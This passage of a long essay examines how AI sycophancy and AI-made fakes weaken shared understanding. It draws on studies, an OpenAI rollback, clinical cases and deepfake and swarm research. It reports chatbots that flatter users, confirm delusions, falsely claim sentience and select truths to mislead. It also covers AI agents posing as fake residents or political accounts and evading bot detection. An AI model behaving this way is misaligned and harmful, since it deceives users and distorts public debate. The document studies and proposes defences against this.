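OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where this happened quickly. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Its training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About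 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's instructions after two days and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

Before its release, the update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The users' ratings were unlikely to reveal the fault, which was that the model pleased them too much.

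Withdrawing one update did not solve the problem. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affected the whole industry and that fully fixing it would take larger changes to how companies develop and train models. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found sycophancy in all 11 models tested. Earlier tests had mostly checked whether a model agreed with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Personal questions rarely have such a clear answer, so Cheng and colleagues measured how often a model endorsed what the user had done.

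On about 3,000 ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47 percent more than human advisers did. The researchers also tested them on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted every poster in this set to be in the wrong, but the models sided with 51 percent of them. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of statements about harmful or deceitful actions. The human answers came from popular Reddit comments and advice columnists, who may be blunter than a friend would be, so the gap between an assistant and the friend it replaces could be smaller.

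### Why agreement feels like evidence

Suppose Marta begins with 10 percent confidence that the seed is to blame, or odds of 1 to 9. She treats the assistant as an informed adviser who is 1.5 times as likely to agree with her if she is right as if she is wrong. Each agreement then multiplies her odds by 1.5. Ten agreements multiply them by about 58, raising them to 6.4 to 1, or about 87 percent confidence.

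The assistant would have agreed with her whatever was killing the wheat, so its replies carried no information. The correct multiplier was 1, and she should still be at 10 percent. Even an honest adviser repeating one opinion ten times should not have moved her this far, because the calculation treats the replies as ten people's independent findings. If she had counted her brother's disagreement as 6-to-1 evidence against her theory, her confidence would have dropped to about 52 percent.

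Her mistake looks easy to avoid, but Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, argue that careful reasoning gives only partial protection. They simulated an ideal Bayesian reasoner, meaning someone who changes her confidence exactly as probability theory requires. She wants to know whether a vaccine is safe, which in the simulation it is, and she starts at 50 percent. Each round of conversation has four steps:

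1. The user states an opinion. The more confident she is that the vaccine is dangerous, the more likely she is to say so.
2. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The chatbot tells her something. An impartial chatbot picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one picks whatever will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, and it may make this up.
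4. The user updates her confidence, and the next round begins.

A sycophantic chatbot reinforces whichever answer about vaccines a user happens to lean towards, without being set up to promote either one. If she leans towards the wrong answer, she is more likely to state it, the chatbot then supports it, and she leans further. The same process makes her certain of the truth if she starts out leaning that way.

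The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure that the vaccine was dangerous. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when only 10 percent of the replies were sycophantic, and it happened in half the conversations when all the replies were. The paper cites an estimate that a range of leading models behaved sycophantically 50 to 70 percent of the time.

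The user in these runs reasons perfectly but has one false belief, that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues tried two remedies. They first restricted the chatbot to reporting true evidence, which made the spirals less common but didn't end them, because the chatbot could still select which truths to mention. Spirals became much rarer when they instead warned the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic and let her infer from its replies how often it was. She quickly detected a chatbot that flattered her most of the time, but one that did so in 10 to 50 percent of its replies still misled her more often than an impartial one. When the researchers combined the remedies, a chatbot restricted to the truth misled the warned user more often than one that could lie, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

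The remaining risk to the warned user must be small because her picture of the chatbot is correct. When she is 99 percent sure of something, she will be wrong only about once in a hundred times, averaged over all the chatbots she thinks she might meet. Most of the danger in the simulation comes from trusting the chatbot too much. But real people may not use a warning as well as she does. The paper describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral.

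The simulated user also has no other sources of information, such as a doctor or a newspaper, so the fourth step of the story has already happened when the conversation begins. A real person with one good outside source would be much harder to mislead.

### What flattery does to ordinary users

Cheng and colleagues asked 800 participants to recall a real conflict and discuss it with an AI for eight rounds. Half of them got a model that took their side about as often as commercial assistants do, and half got one that did not. The first group rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. In a similar experiment, 804 people each read about a dispute and one AI reply to it, and imagined being the person who had asked. The differences were larger, at 62 percent for feeling in the right and 28 percent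 for willingness to make amends.

Neither personality nor attitudes to AI made much difference to the results, so the effect isn't limited to gullible people. One likely reason is that the flattering model mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and said less about how that person might see it. But the other model did not take the participant's side, so part of the gap could come from that model making people more apologetic than they would have been on their own.

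Participants in both experiments rated the flattering replies about 9 percent better. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. In the persuasion experiments, most of the effect of a single conversation was gone months later. A campaign would therefore have to reach its voters again to maintain the effect, whereas users of a flattering assistant come back on their own.

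The fourth step, in which people consult friends and critics less, has weaker support. People who want to use an assistant again may still consult their friends. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which 30 percent of teenagers said they talked to an AI instead of real people for "serious conversations". That figure does not separate teenagers who would otherwise have talked to a friend from those who would have talked to nobody, and an assistant harms the first group's contact with reality more than the second's.

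### How often it happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, from Anthropic and two other institutions, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, in one week of December 2025. They found that about 1 in 1,300 (0.076 percent) had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, meaning that Claude confirmed a delusion or gave invented information. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

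Milder problems were far more common, especially in personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

When Claude distorted reality, it most often did so by validating what the user already believed, and rarely by inventing things. A typical user asked for confirmation, received it, built on it and asked again, as Marta did. In some conversations, Claude answered "CONFIRMED" to people who thought intelligence agencies or their relatives were conspiring against them. In 0.048 percent of all conversations, the researchers saw signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of it.

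In the study, conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. The share was well below average for conversations in which someone regretted acting on Claude's advice. Users seem to give an assistant lower ratings for harm they notice, but people who have adopted a false belief usually don't know it is false. A company that trains on such ratings will correct the mistakes users notice, but may encourage those that leave users with false beliefs.

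Potentially harmful conversations became more common among those that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. The models changed during that year, but users may also have become more willing to discuss painful subjects, and the group of people leaving ratings may have changed.

### Clinical cases, and the problem of cause

Psychiatrists define delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Marta doesn't have one, since a laboratory report might still change her mind. People with clinical delusions need care and protection even if they don't affect anyone else's decisions. But collective irrationality would come mainly from people like Marta, who are mildly wrong and far more numerous.

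News reports often use the term "AI psychosis" for both groups. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases of people who became dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long chatbot conversations. They also cite links between serious cases and at least 14 deaths. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, these would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

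OpenAI's figures count people who show signs of illness while using ChatGPT, not people whom ChatGPT made ill. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 1 person in 300, so a service this large will have many users with psychosis even if it does them no harm. OpenAI also warns that even an accurate test for a very rare condition can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

*“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a review of hospital records at a large medical centre linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients. In 61 percent of these cases, the patient was having a first episode of psychosis. Chatbots may have triggered the illness in some of these patients. But the illness may also have come first, since people in a first episode often have no diagnosis or treatment yet and may spend long hours telling others, including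 chatbots, about their beliefs. Either explanation could account for the many first-episode patients, and in both cases a chatbot that agrees with everything could make the symptoms worse.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence of what happens inside the conversations. Its 391,562 messages come from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21 percent the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Nearly 38 percent of replies suggested that the user had unusual abilities or special importance, according to *AI chatbots may mirror users' delusions in conversations, shows study* (Singh, 2026).

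The participants volunteered these logs because something had gone wrong, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no delusions. The study therefore shows what a spiral looks like, but not how many people experience one. It also can't show that flattery caused the spirals, because the same models flatter millions of people who stay well. A better test would compare hospital admissions before and after a company changes its model, since such a change reaches healthy and vulnerable users at the same time.

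### From private revelations to shared doctrines

In the fifth step, people with similar beliefs find each other and their assistants help keep them together. Some people seem to be trying to start such groups. One participant in Moore and colleagues' study tried to create a church, and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions. Another asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into one conversation after another, refining it along the way. Sharma and colleagues found groups of conversations in which Claude told users that they were prophets, shamans or gods, and helped them build theological systems around the idea.

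None of this is evidence that anyone else joined. Most would-be prophets have had few followers, partly because founding a religion is hard work. An assistant can do some of that work by writing scripture in a few hours and answering followers' doubts at any time of day.

But flattery also weakens a group's discipline. A follower who begins to doubt the prophet can ask her own assistant, which will probably agree with her doubts too. A movement built around one person's revelation may soon split as assistants support each member's own revelations. Groups like Marta's would last longer, because their members agreed about the seed before they met. A group could also give its members the same instructions for their assistants, which would make the assistants more like the party apps in the previous story.

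### Can flattery stop a society from deciding?

The most doubtful step in this argument is the one from harmed individuals to a society that can't make decisions. Severe cases are too rare to change many votes. They also push people in different directions, since one person thinks he is a prophet and another thinks the police are following her. Societies have always included some people with delusions and have still built hospitals and signed treaties.

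The case for worrying depends on mild effects that reach many people, because an effect too small to notice in one person could matter when many people have to agree. If a deal requires five groups to give some ground, and each is 80 percent likely to do so, the deal succeeds about 33 percent of the time. If flattery makes each group a tenth less likely to give ground, lowering its chance to 72 percent, the deal succeeds only 19 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, though willingness to repair a conflict did fall by a tenth in the live experiment. That experiment used questionnaire ratings about quarrels with friends and relatives, and nobody has shown that the effect carries over to politics.

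Assistants can also bring people back to the facts. In the simulation, an impartial chatbot almost never made anyone certain of a falsehood, and AI chatbots have talked real people out of conspiracy theories through patient conversation. If assistants correct ten common errors for each private theory they encourage, the public may end up better informed. The net effect could go either way and will depend heavily on how sycophantic the popular assistants are.

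Many governments can also act without everyone's agreement. The one in the story could have sent its own crews to burn the fields and paid the farmers for their losses. So flattery is most dangerous when a remedy needs voluntary cooperation from nearly everybody, as some vaccination campaigns do. It could also lead to disaster in a different way, by misleading the few people at the top of a government.

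Experiments on individuals can't settle whether agreeable assistants weaken a community's contact with reality, just as the trial of the advice bot in *TASRA* couldn't reveal its effect on groups of friends. Researchers could give everyone in some villages a flattering assistant and everyone in others a blunt one for a year, then check how many of the basic facts in a local dispute people on both sides still accepted.

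### Changing the reward

The earliest chance to stop this is during training. Developers could give less weight to thumbs-up ratings, or ask people for a rating a month later, when they know how the advice turned out. Delayed ratings would help identify bad advice about a job or a marriage but miss many false beliefs. Marta, for example, would still give the assistant a thumbs-up a month later. Catching her error requires a rater who knows about wheat and has no wish to please her.

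Sharma and colleagues tested how a modern training reward affects sycophancy. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to overstep, for example by confirming a dubious claim, and generated 32 replies to each. A preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then chose the best reply to each prompt. Its choices were harmful about as often as replies picked at random. This reward didn't discourage flattery, though raw user ratings might have encouraged it more. Developers who want less sycophancy will probably have to penalise it directly.

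### Testing before release

After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would hold back a model that behaved badly even if users liked it. The company later reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent in GPT-5, according to Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*.

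Independent tests suggest that developers' choices make a large difference to whether chatbots reinforce delusions. Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds* describes a preprint by psychologists and psychiatrists at the City University of New York and King's College London, who invented a depressed, lonely user called Lee. Lee first wonders whether the world is a simulation, then becomes more deluded as the conversation goes on. The researchers tested five models, both in new conversations and after long ones. They rated GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro Preview as high-risk, but not GPT-5.2 Instant or Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4o accepted Lee's claim that their reflection had done something wrong. Luke Nicholls, the lead author, called the reinforcement of delusions "a preventable alignment failure".

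*DelusionEval* (2026), a more recent benchmark, tests newer models, and a higher score means more of a worrying behaviour. GPT-5.4 scored well below GPT-4o on all three measures of inappropriate relationships with users, with 21 against 50 on the measure where both did worst. On four measures related to delusions, Grok 4.20 scored between 62 and 85, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 12 and 52. But on one measure of sycophancy the two were almost level, at 77 and 74. Developers have apparently made more progress against the behaviour that leads to lawsuits than against everyday flattery, which matters more for collective irrationality.

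### Breaks, referrals and other people

OpenAI's October 2025 changes take effect later, during the conversation. ChatGPT now suggests breaks in long sessions, offers crisis hotlines and moves sensitive conversations to safer models. In the company's automated test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 92 percent of the time, up from 27 percent for the previous version. Clinicians saw a smaller improvement, finding 39 percent fewer bad responses than with GPT-4o, but they agreed on which responses were bad only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

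Long conversations are a sensible place to intervene. Moore and colleagues found that declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations, though they couldn't tell whether such messages kept people talking or long conversations produced the messages. But a reminder to take a break would not have helped Marta, who asked ten short questions spread over a whole season.

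Marta needed a reason to talk to her brother. OpenAI now trains ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people when a user seems too attached to it, and developers could extend this to factual disputes. The assistant could ask Marta who disagrees with her and what that person has seen that she hasn't. It could also tell her that it has given her the same opinion ten times and that the repetition adds nothing. Both changes would be easy to make, and they act directly on the third and fourth steps. Companies could use their own data to find out whether people would follow such suggestions or just find them annoying.

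### Companion-chatbot rules

Governments have started by regulating companion chatbots. California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. Its internet regulator's December 2025 draft required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and barred providers from designing services to replace social contact or create dependence.

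These measures may protect lonely and suicidal people, which is reason enough to have them. But they would do little in cases like the wheat one, because neither California's law nor the Chinese draft limits how often an assistant may agree with someone who is wrong. Such a limit would probably require officials to judge what is true.

In December 2025, 42 US state attorneys general took a broader approach, writing to AI companies to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and warning that the companies could face legal action. Requiring companies to publish the results of independent sycophancy tests would be easier to enforce than a ban, and it would let people choose a less flattering assistant.

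### Will companies want less flattery?

Many people may not want an assistant that disagrees with them. Participants in the experiments preferred the flattering model, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to make their models less agreeable. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Some of them may have benefited from GPT-4o's warmth, which differs from its readiness to agree, though the two are hard to separate in training. The Decoder reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors. A company that thinks this way will be reluctant to encourage its users to talk to other people instead.

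Companies have a strong incentive to build assistants that agree with their users, but they haven't always followed it. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4o in early 2026, after lawsuits over delusions and suicides, even though the model was still popular. Businesses also pay for accuracy. A firm that uses an assistant to check its accounts loses money if the assistant approves a mistake, so it has reason to buy one that disagrees. Marta has no such reason until the harvest fails, and even then her assistant may agree with her if she blames the seed.

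## Fake evidence and fake people make checking too costly

A laboratory report might still have changed Marta's mind about her wheat. In the third story, also invented, people can't tell whether such a report really came from a laboratory. A mining company stores its waste behind an earth dam above a small town in a valley.

1. Convincing fakes become nearly free. For a year, videos of the dam bursting go round the town. Activists make some of them and bored teenagers make the rest.
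2. Coordinated AI accounts simulate public agreement. A contractor for the mine runs 3,000 accounts that pose as residents. They have jobs, children and opinions about football, and whenever the dam comes up they think it's fine.
3. The company dismisses real evidence as fake. A night guard called Tomas films muddy water coming through the base of the dam, and the company replies that this is the fortieth AI video of the year.
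4. People stop checking and believe their own side. The town's engineer needs a day to check each clip and has sixty waiting. Families who already distrusted the mine leave that night. Families who live on its wages stay, and the dam fails two days later.

Hardly anyone in the town believed a fake. The residents had realized, correctly, that they could learn very little from a video of the dam, so they relied on what they already thought of the mine. Those who stayed came to harm because of this reasonable distrust, whereas public worry about deepfakes (realistic recordings made or altered by AI) is mostly about people being too trusting.

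### What a passed check is worth

Suppose the engineer has a quick check that passes 95 percent of genuine clips and 20 percent of fakes. If 1 percent of 10,000 clips are fake, 9,405 of the 9,900 genuine clips pass and so do 20 of the 100 fakes, so 99.8 percent of the clips that pass are genuine. If 80 percent are fake, 1,900 of the 2,000 genuine clips pass and so do 1,600 of the 8,000 fakes. Only 54 percent of the clips that pass are then genuine, even though the check's pass rates for genuine and fake clips haven't changed.

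The engineer could run more checks. If the checks were independent, a clip would have to pass four before she could again be 99 percent sure it was genuine. Each check wrongly rejects 5 percent of genuine clips, so four would reject almost a fifth of them. She would also have to start with 10,000 clips for 2,000 of them to be genuine, up from about 2,020.

The same arithmetic measures the liar's dividend, a term the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced for the advantage a guilty person gains when people can dismiss real evidence as fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as the probability that an unsigned recording that has passed the check is fake. In the engineer's case, it rises from 0.2 percent to 46 percent. The liar's advantage depends on how common the public believes fakes to be, so exaggerated warnings about deepfakes also help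 him.

### How well people and software spot fakes

Most people have no check as good as the engineer's. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested videos of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, a format that suits political fraud. It used seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 to make 2,420 five-second clips, and collected 271 real ones for comparison. People recognised 76 percent of the real clips but only 52.6 percent of the fakes. They caught about 70 and 75 percent of the fakes in two other collections, which consist mostly of altered or animated faces.

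At this level of accuracy, a viewer who judges a clip to be real will be right 62 percent of the time if half of all clips are fake, and 29 percent of the time if 80 percent are.

Detection software did little better. Shykula and colleagues tested how often each of nine recent detectors rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. Guessing would score 50 percent. One detector fell from 94 percent on an earlier collection to 50 percent on the new clips, where the best detector scored 70 percent. All nine were trained on an older set of manipulated faces, so training on newer fakes would probably help, at least until the next generator came out.

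The clips were also silent, which makes the test harder than real life. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports higher accuracy, 76 percent overall, but participants made more mistakes on fakes than on real videos and felt just as confident about them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), fakes that combine video, sound and text seem easier to detect than text or sound alone. In one study it cites, people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 percent of the time. Familiarity with the person shown may not help either, since participants in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) correctly judged only 23 percent of high-quality fakes of familiar people, perhaps because generators have had more footage of famous people to train on.

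The three open generators in *DF26* took between 3 and 33 minutes to make a clip on one high-end graphics processor. Assuming the processor rents for $3 an hour, a clip costs between 15 cents and $1.65 to make, far less than it would cost to pay a person to check it.

### Fake people

A false video can mislead people on its own, but it is more convincing when other people seem to believe it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) describes how AI could create fake people who appear to believe it. The paper defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied voices, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. The agents need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Platforms caught older networks of automated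 accounts by looking for similar messages posted at similar times. A swarm could vary its slang, arguments and posting hours, which would make it harder to detect this way.

Agreement among many people is evidence only if they made up their minds separately. A resident who hears from 40 neighbours that the dam is fine should take that seriously. But if the contractor's software is posing as 35 of them, she has heard from only five neighbours and the contractor, who is paid by the mine.

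Exposing the swarm would not undo all the damage. Schroeder and colleagues expect that once people realise how much online speech may come from machines, they will trust platforms less and retreat into private groups or stop posting. Some operators may want to be caught, because exposure also spreads confusion and makes it easier to dismiss real people with unwelcome opinions as bots. Private groups can be more polite and provide more context than a public platform, but their members meet fewer people who disagree with them.

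In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, with people supplying strategy and local knowledge and AI supplying volume, translation and believable characters.

In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts, and that Claude had decided when each one should comment on, like or share other people's posts. None of the content went viral. In a state-backed campaign that Schroeder and colleagues cite, the switch to AI coincided with an increase in articles, and a survey experiment found no loss of credibility. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. It seems to be aimed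 mainly at the programs that gather text for training language models, so its claims could reach someone who asks a chatbot to check a rumour.

These cases show that AI makes such operations cheaper, but they don't show that the operations change minds. Before generative AI, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter during the 2016 US election. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The agency also wanted to spread distrust, which measuring opinions and turnout would not detect.

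Fake agreement might mislead people who report public opinion more than it misleads the public. In the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region, only 36 percent of people used the internet in 2025, so most would never see a swarm's posts. Radio was the most widely used source of news across 38 African countries surveyed. But Schroeder and colleagues point out that those online include journalists, officials and religious leaders, whose impressions influence radio programmes and conversation. A label or correction on the original post wouldn't reach radio listeners.

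### Does crying "fake" work?

Suspicion of fake videos could mislead people even before convincing fakes existed. In January 2019, Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after months out of public view. According to *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021), soldiers who believed the video was fake attempted a coup, and the video later turned out to be real.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the first experiments on whether politicians benefit from such claims. Across five studies, the researchers showed over 15,000 American adults real scandals in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some participants then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays, and another blamed political opponents.

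When participants had read about the scandal, the two versions of the claim raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations, which are modest but useful gains from one short statement. Support rose even among the other party's supporters. In the study with the clearest question about belief, the share who thought the politician had really made the scandalous remark fell from 44 percent to about 35 percent. When participants had watched the scandal on video, the claim made no detectable difference in three of four tests.

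The result for video was reassuring, but Schiff and colleagues collected their data in 2021 and 2022, when few people had seen a convincing AI video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested video again in early 2024. They showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring through a speech. Half then read an apology from the politician, and half read the politician's false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 when they lied and about 3.0 when they apologised. People who read the lie were also more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

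Much of this gap may be a penalty for apologising. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk at work, while saying nothing would have left room for doubt. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that the belief that the video was fake accounts for only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point difference. The experiment suggests that video no longer protects the truth as well as it seemed to in 2021, but the part due to AI is small.

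False claims that real evidence is fake don't always work. In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated, although investigations found it authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examined 105 of the most-liked comments on his statement. More than 91 percent expressed distrust of it, and about 2 percent believed him. Many commenters argued that AI could not have produced the recording's inside jokes, local slang and overlapping speech. That was a good argument in 2023, but it gets weaker as AI generators improve.

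None of these experiments found that a claim of fakery reduced trust in the media compared with saying nothing. Each participant saw only one or two such claims, though, and trust was already low. In the American studies, between 23 and 33 percent of people who had seen no false claim said they trusted the media. Nobody has yet measured whether trust survives years of such denials.

### Wanting to check

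Better tools won't help much if people have stopped wanting to know. Oliver Sourbut made this point in a comment on an article by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. He treats good collective understanding as something like the product of how hard people try to understand and how well they can. To use invented numbers, if a tool doubled people's ability to check claims but their effort fell by two-thirds, they would still be worse off.

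Sourbut suspects that motivation is most of the problem. He contrasts truth-seeking with "tribal cognition", in which people say and even believe things to keep up their alliances. He thinks people slip into it when they feel threatened, and when the truth is so hard to find that looking for it is rarely worthwhile. Convincing fakes add to the second cause by making people "correctly recognise that it's hard to tell at all", after which they retreat into tribal cognition.

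The Sudanese comments fit this description. Mohamed also studied reactions to a recording that really was AI-generated, in which the head of the army appeared to order attacks on civilians. About 82 percent of the comments rejected the post, but only about 10 percent of the reasons given concerned AI, while 37 percent attacked the person who had posted the recording. Another 16 percent of the comments accepted the recording as real and defended what the general seemed to have said. These people would have reacted in much the same way to a genuine recording. Comments that attract many likes are a poor sample of a population, particularly in a civil war, so these percentages are weak evidence of Sudanese opinion as a whole.

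The fourth step is still unconfirmed because there is no evidence that people check less as fakes become more common. Researchers could test this by showing the same people a surprising clip every year and recording how many look for a second source before sharing it.

### The sceptics

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that false stories were already abundant, and that most people see few of them because they pay little attention to unreliable sources. The minority who seek out such stories can already find more than they could read. More false stories therefore wouldn't increase belief much, and neither would more convincing ones, because people who want to believe a story already accept a crude fake or an old photograph with a new caption.

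The 2024 elections supported them. Meta said that during that year's major elections, AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. *Combatting deepfakes* (2024) describes one of the real incidents, in which a fake voice of Joe Biden urged New Hampshire voters in January 2024 to save their votes for November instead of voting in the primary. But the feared wave of fakes did not come, just as it hadn't in 2020. In Sudan, where war gave both sides strong reasons to deceive, Mohamed found that most disinformation was still ordinary text or real footage out of context.

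The fakes in *DF26* come from generators that did not exist in 2024, and AI has become far more persuasive in conversation since then. Utah Valley University's press release *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026) reports that most American viewers failed to notice that political videos were fake. It also reports that the fakes moved opinion as much as real videos did, but that effect is probably small, because a real political video usually moves opinion very little.

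The sceptics have the stronger argument about whether people believe fakes. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the liar's dividend doesn't require anyone to believe a fake. People only need to feel justified in disbelieving what is genuine, and a few famous fakes might be enough for that.

Distrust can also do some good. It is sensible to stop believing strange videos and start relying on a careful newspaper, and Schroeder and colleagues see signs of renewed demand for accountable journalism. The families below the dam would have been safe if both sides had trusted the engineer and she had had time to look. The outcome therefore depends on whether opposing groups turn to the same sources or to different ones. Tests of deepfake detection can't show which they will do.

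### Marking fakes and signing what is real

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator adds to its output and that software can later detect. It catches careless users of products from cooperative companies, but anyone who runs an open model can leave it out, and heavy editing can damage it. Visible marks are even weaker. Shykula and colleagues paid for access to four commercial generators and obtained clips with no visible mark. The platform's terms kept them from using those generators to fake official statements, but a fraudster might ignore the terms.

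*Combatting deepfakes* proposes making everyone in the supply chain liable, so a negligent company whose service produced the Biden call would face penalties along with the caller. This would give companies a reason to watch for abuse. It would also require developers to keep the technology on their own servers, which is difficult when good open generators are already on people's computers.

The opposite approach is to mark genuine recordings. Under the main industry standard, C2PA, a camera computes a short fingerprint of each file and signs it with a secret key. Editing software adds a signed entry listing its changes. Anyone can check the signatures, and if somebody alters even one pixel without recording it, the fingerprint no longer matches. The result is a verifiable record of where the file came from and how it changed, known as its provenance. This record doesn't prove that the events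 happened as shown, since people can stage a scene or point a signing camera at a screen.

Signatures are also easy to lose. The record is usually attached to the file as extra data, which many platforms discard when they compress an upload. A screenshot loses it too. The clip then looks unsigned, although removing a signature can't make a fake look signed.

That does more harm as signing spreads. Suppose half of all clips are fake and nobody signs anything. A clip that passes the engineer's check is then genuine 83 percent of the time. If 90 percent of genuine clips are now signed, a liar can't credibly call those clips fake. But an unsigned clip that passes the check is genuine only 32 percent of the time, because most genuine clips are signed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats this as a penalty for not signing, which would encourage people to sign. The penalty would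 fall on Tomas, who has an old phone and fears for his job. For people like him, a signature has to show that a real camera made the recording without revealing whose it was, and platforms have to keep the signature attached.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

The 3,000 fake residents would be much harder to run if each account needed a different real person. A service could check once that someone is a real person and give her a digital credential. Cryptography can let a platform confirm that she holds one and hasn't already used it to open another account, without learning her name.

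Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity among the most promising defences, but they warn that it won't solve the whole problem. Millions of people online have no identity documents. Face and iris scans create a store of data that people can't change if it leaks. Thieves can steal verified accounts, and owners could presumably rent them out. If a government can identify an account's owner, dissidents and whistleblowers will stop posting, and the public will lose some of its best sources of inconvenient facts. The researchers therefore suggest verified but anonymous accounts, repeated checks against theft, and small subscription fees. At a dollar a month each, 3,000 accounts would cost the mine's contractor $3,000 a month, which would deter a hobbyist but not a mining company.

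Platforms could also look for suspicious coordination among accounts, without judging whether any message is true. But they have mixed motives, because fake accounts raise the activity figures that attract advertisers. Schroeder and colleagues recommend independent audits, published counts of automated traffic and a ban on earning money from swarm content. A real protest can look coordinated too, so a detector that catches more swarms will also silence more citizens unless they can appeal.

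### Labels

The EU's AI Act requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter rules for obvious art and satire. It also requires companies that make generators to mark their output in a form that software can read. The Act's starting date for both duties, 2 August 2026, has passed. Generators already on the market may have longer to add the mark, because the European Commission proposed amending the Act to give them a delay.

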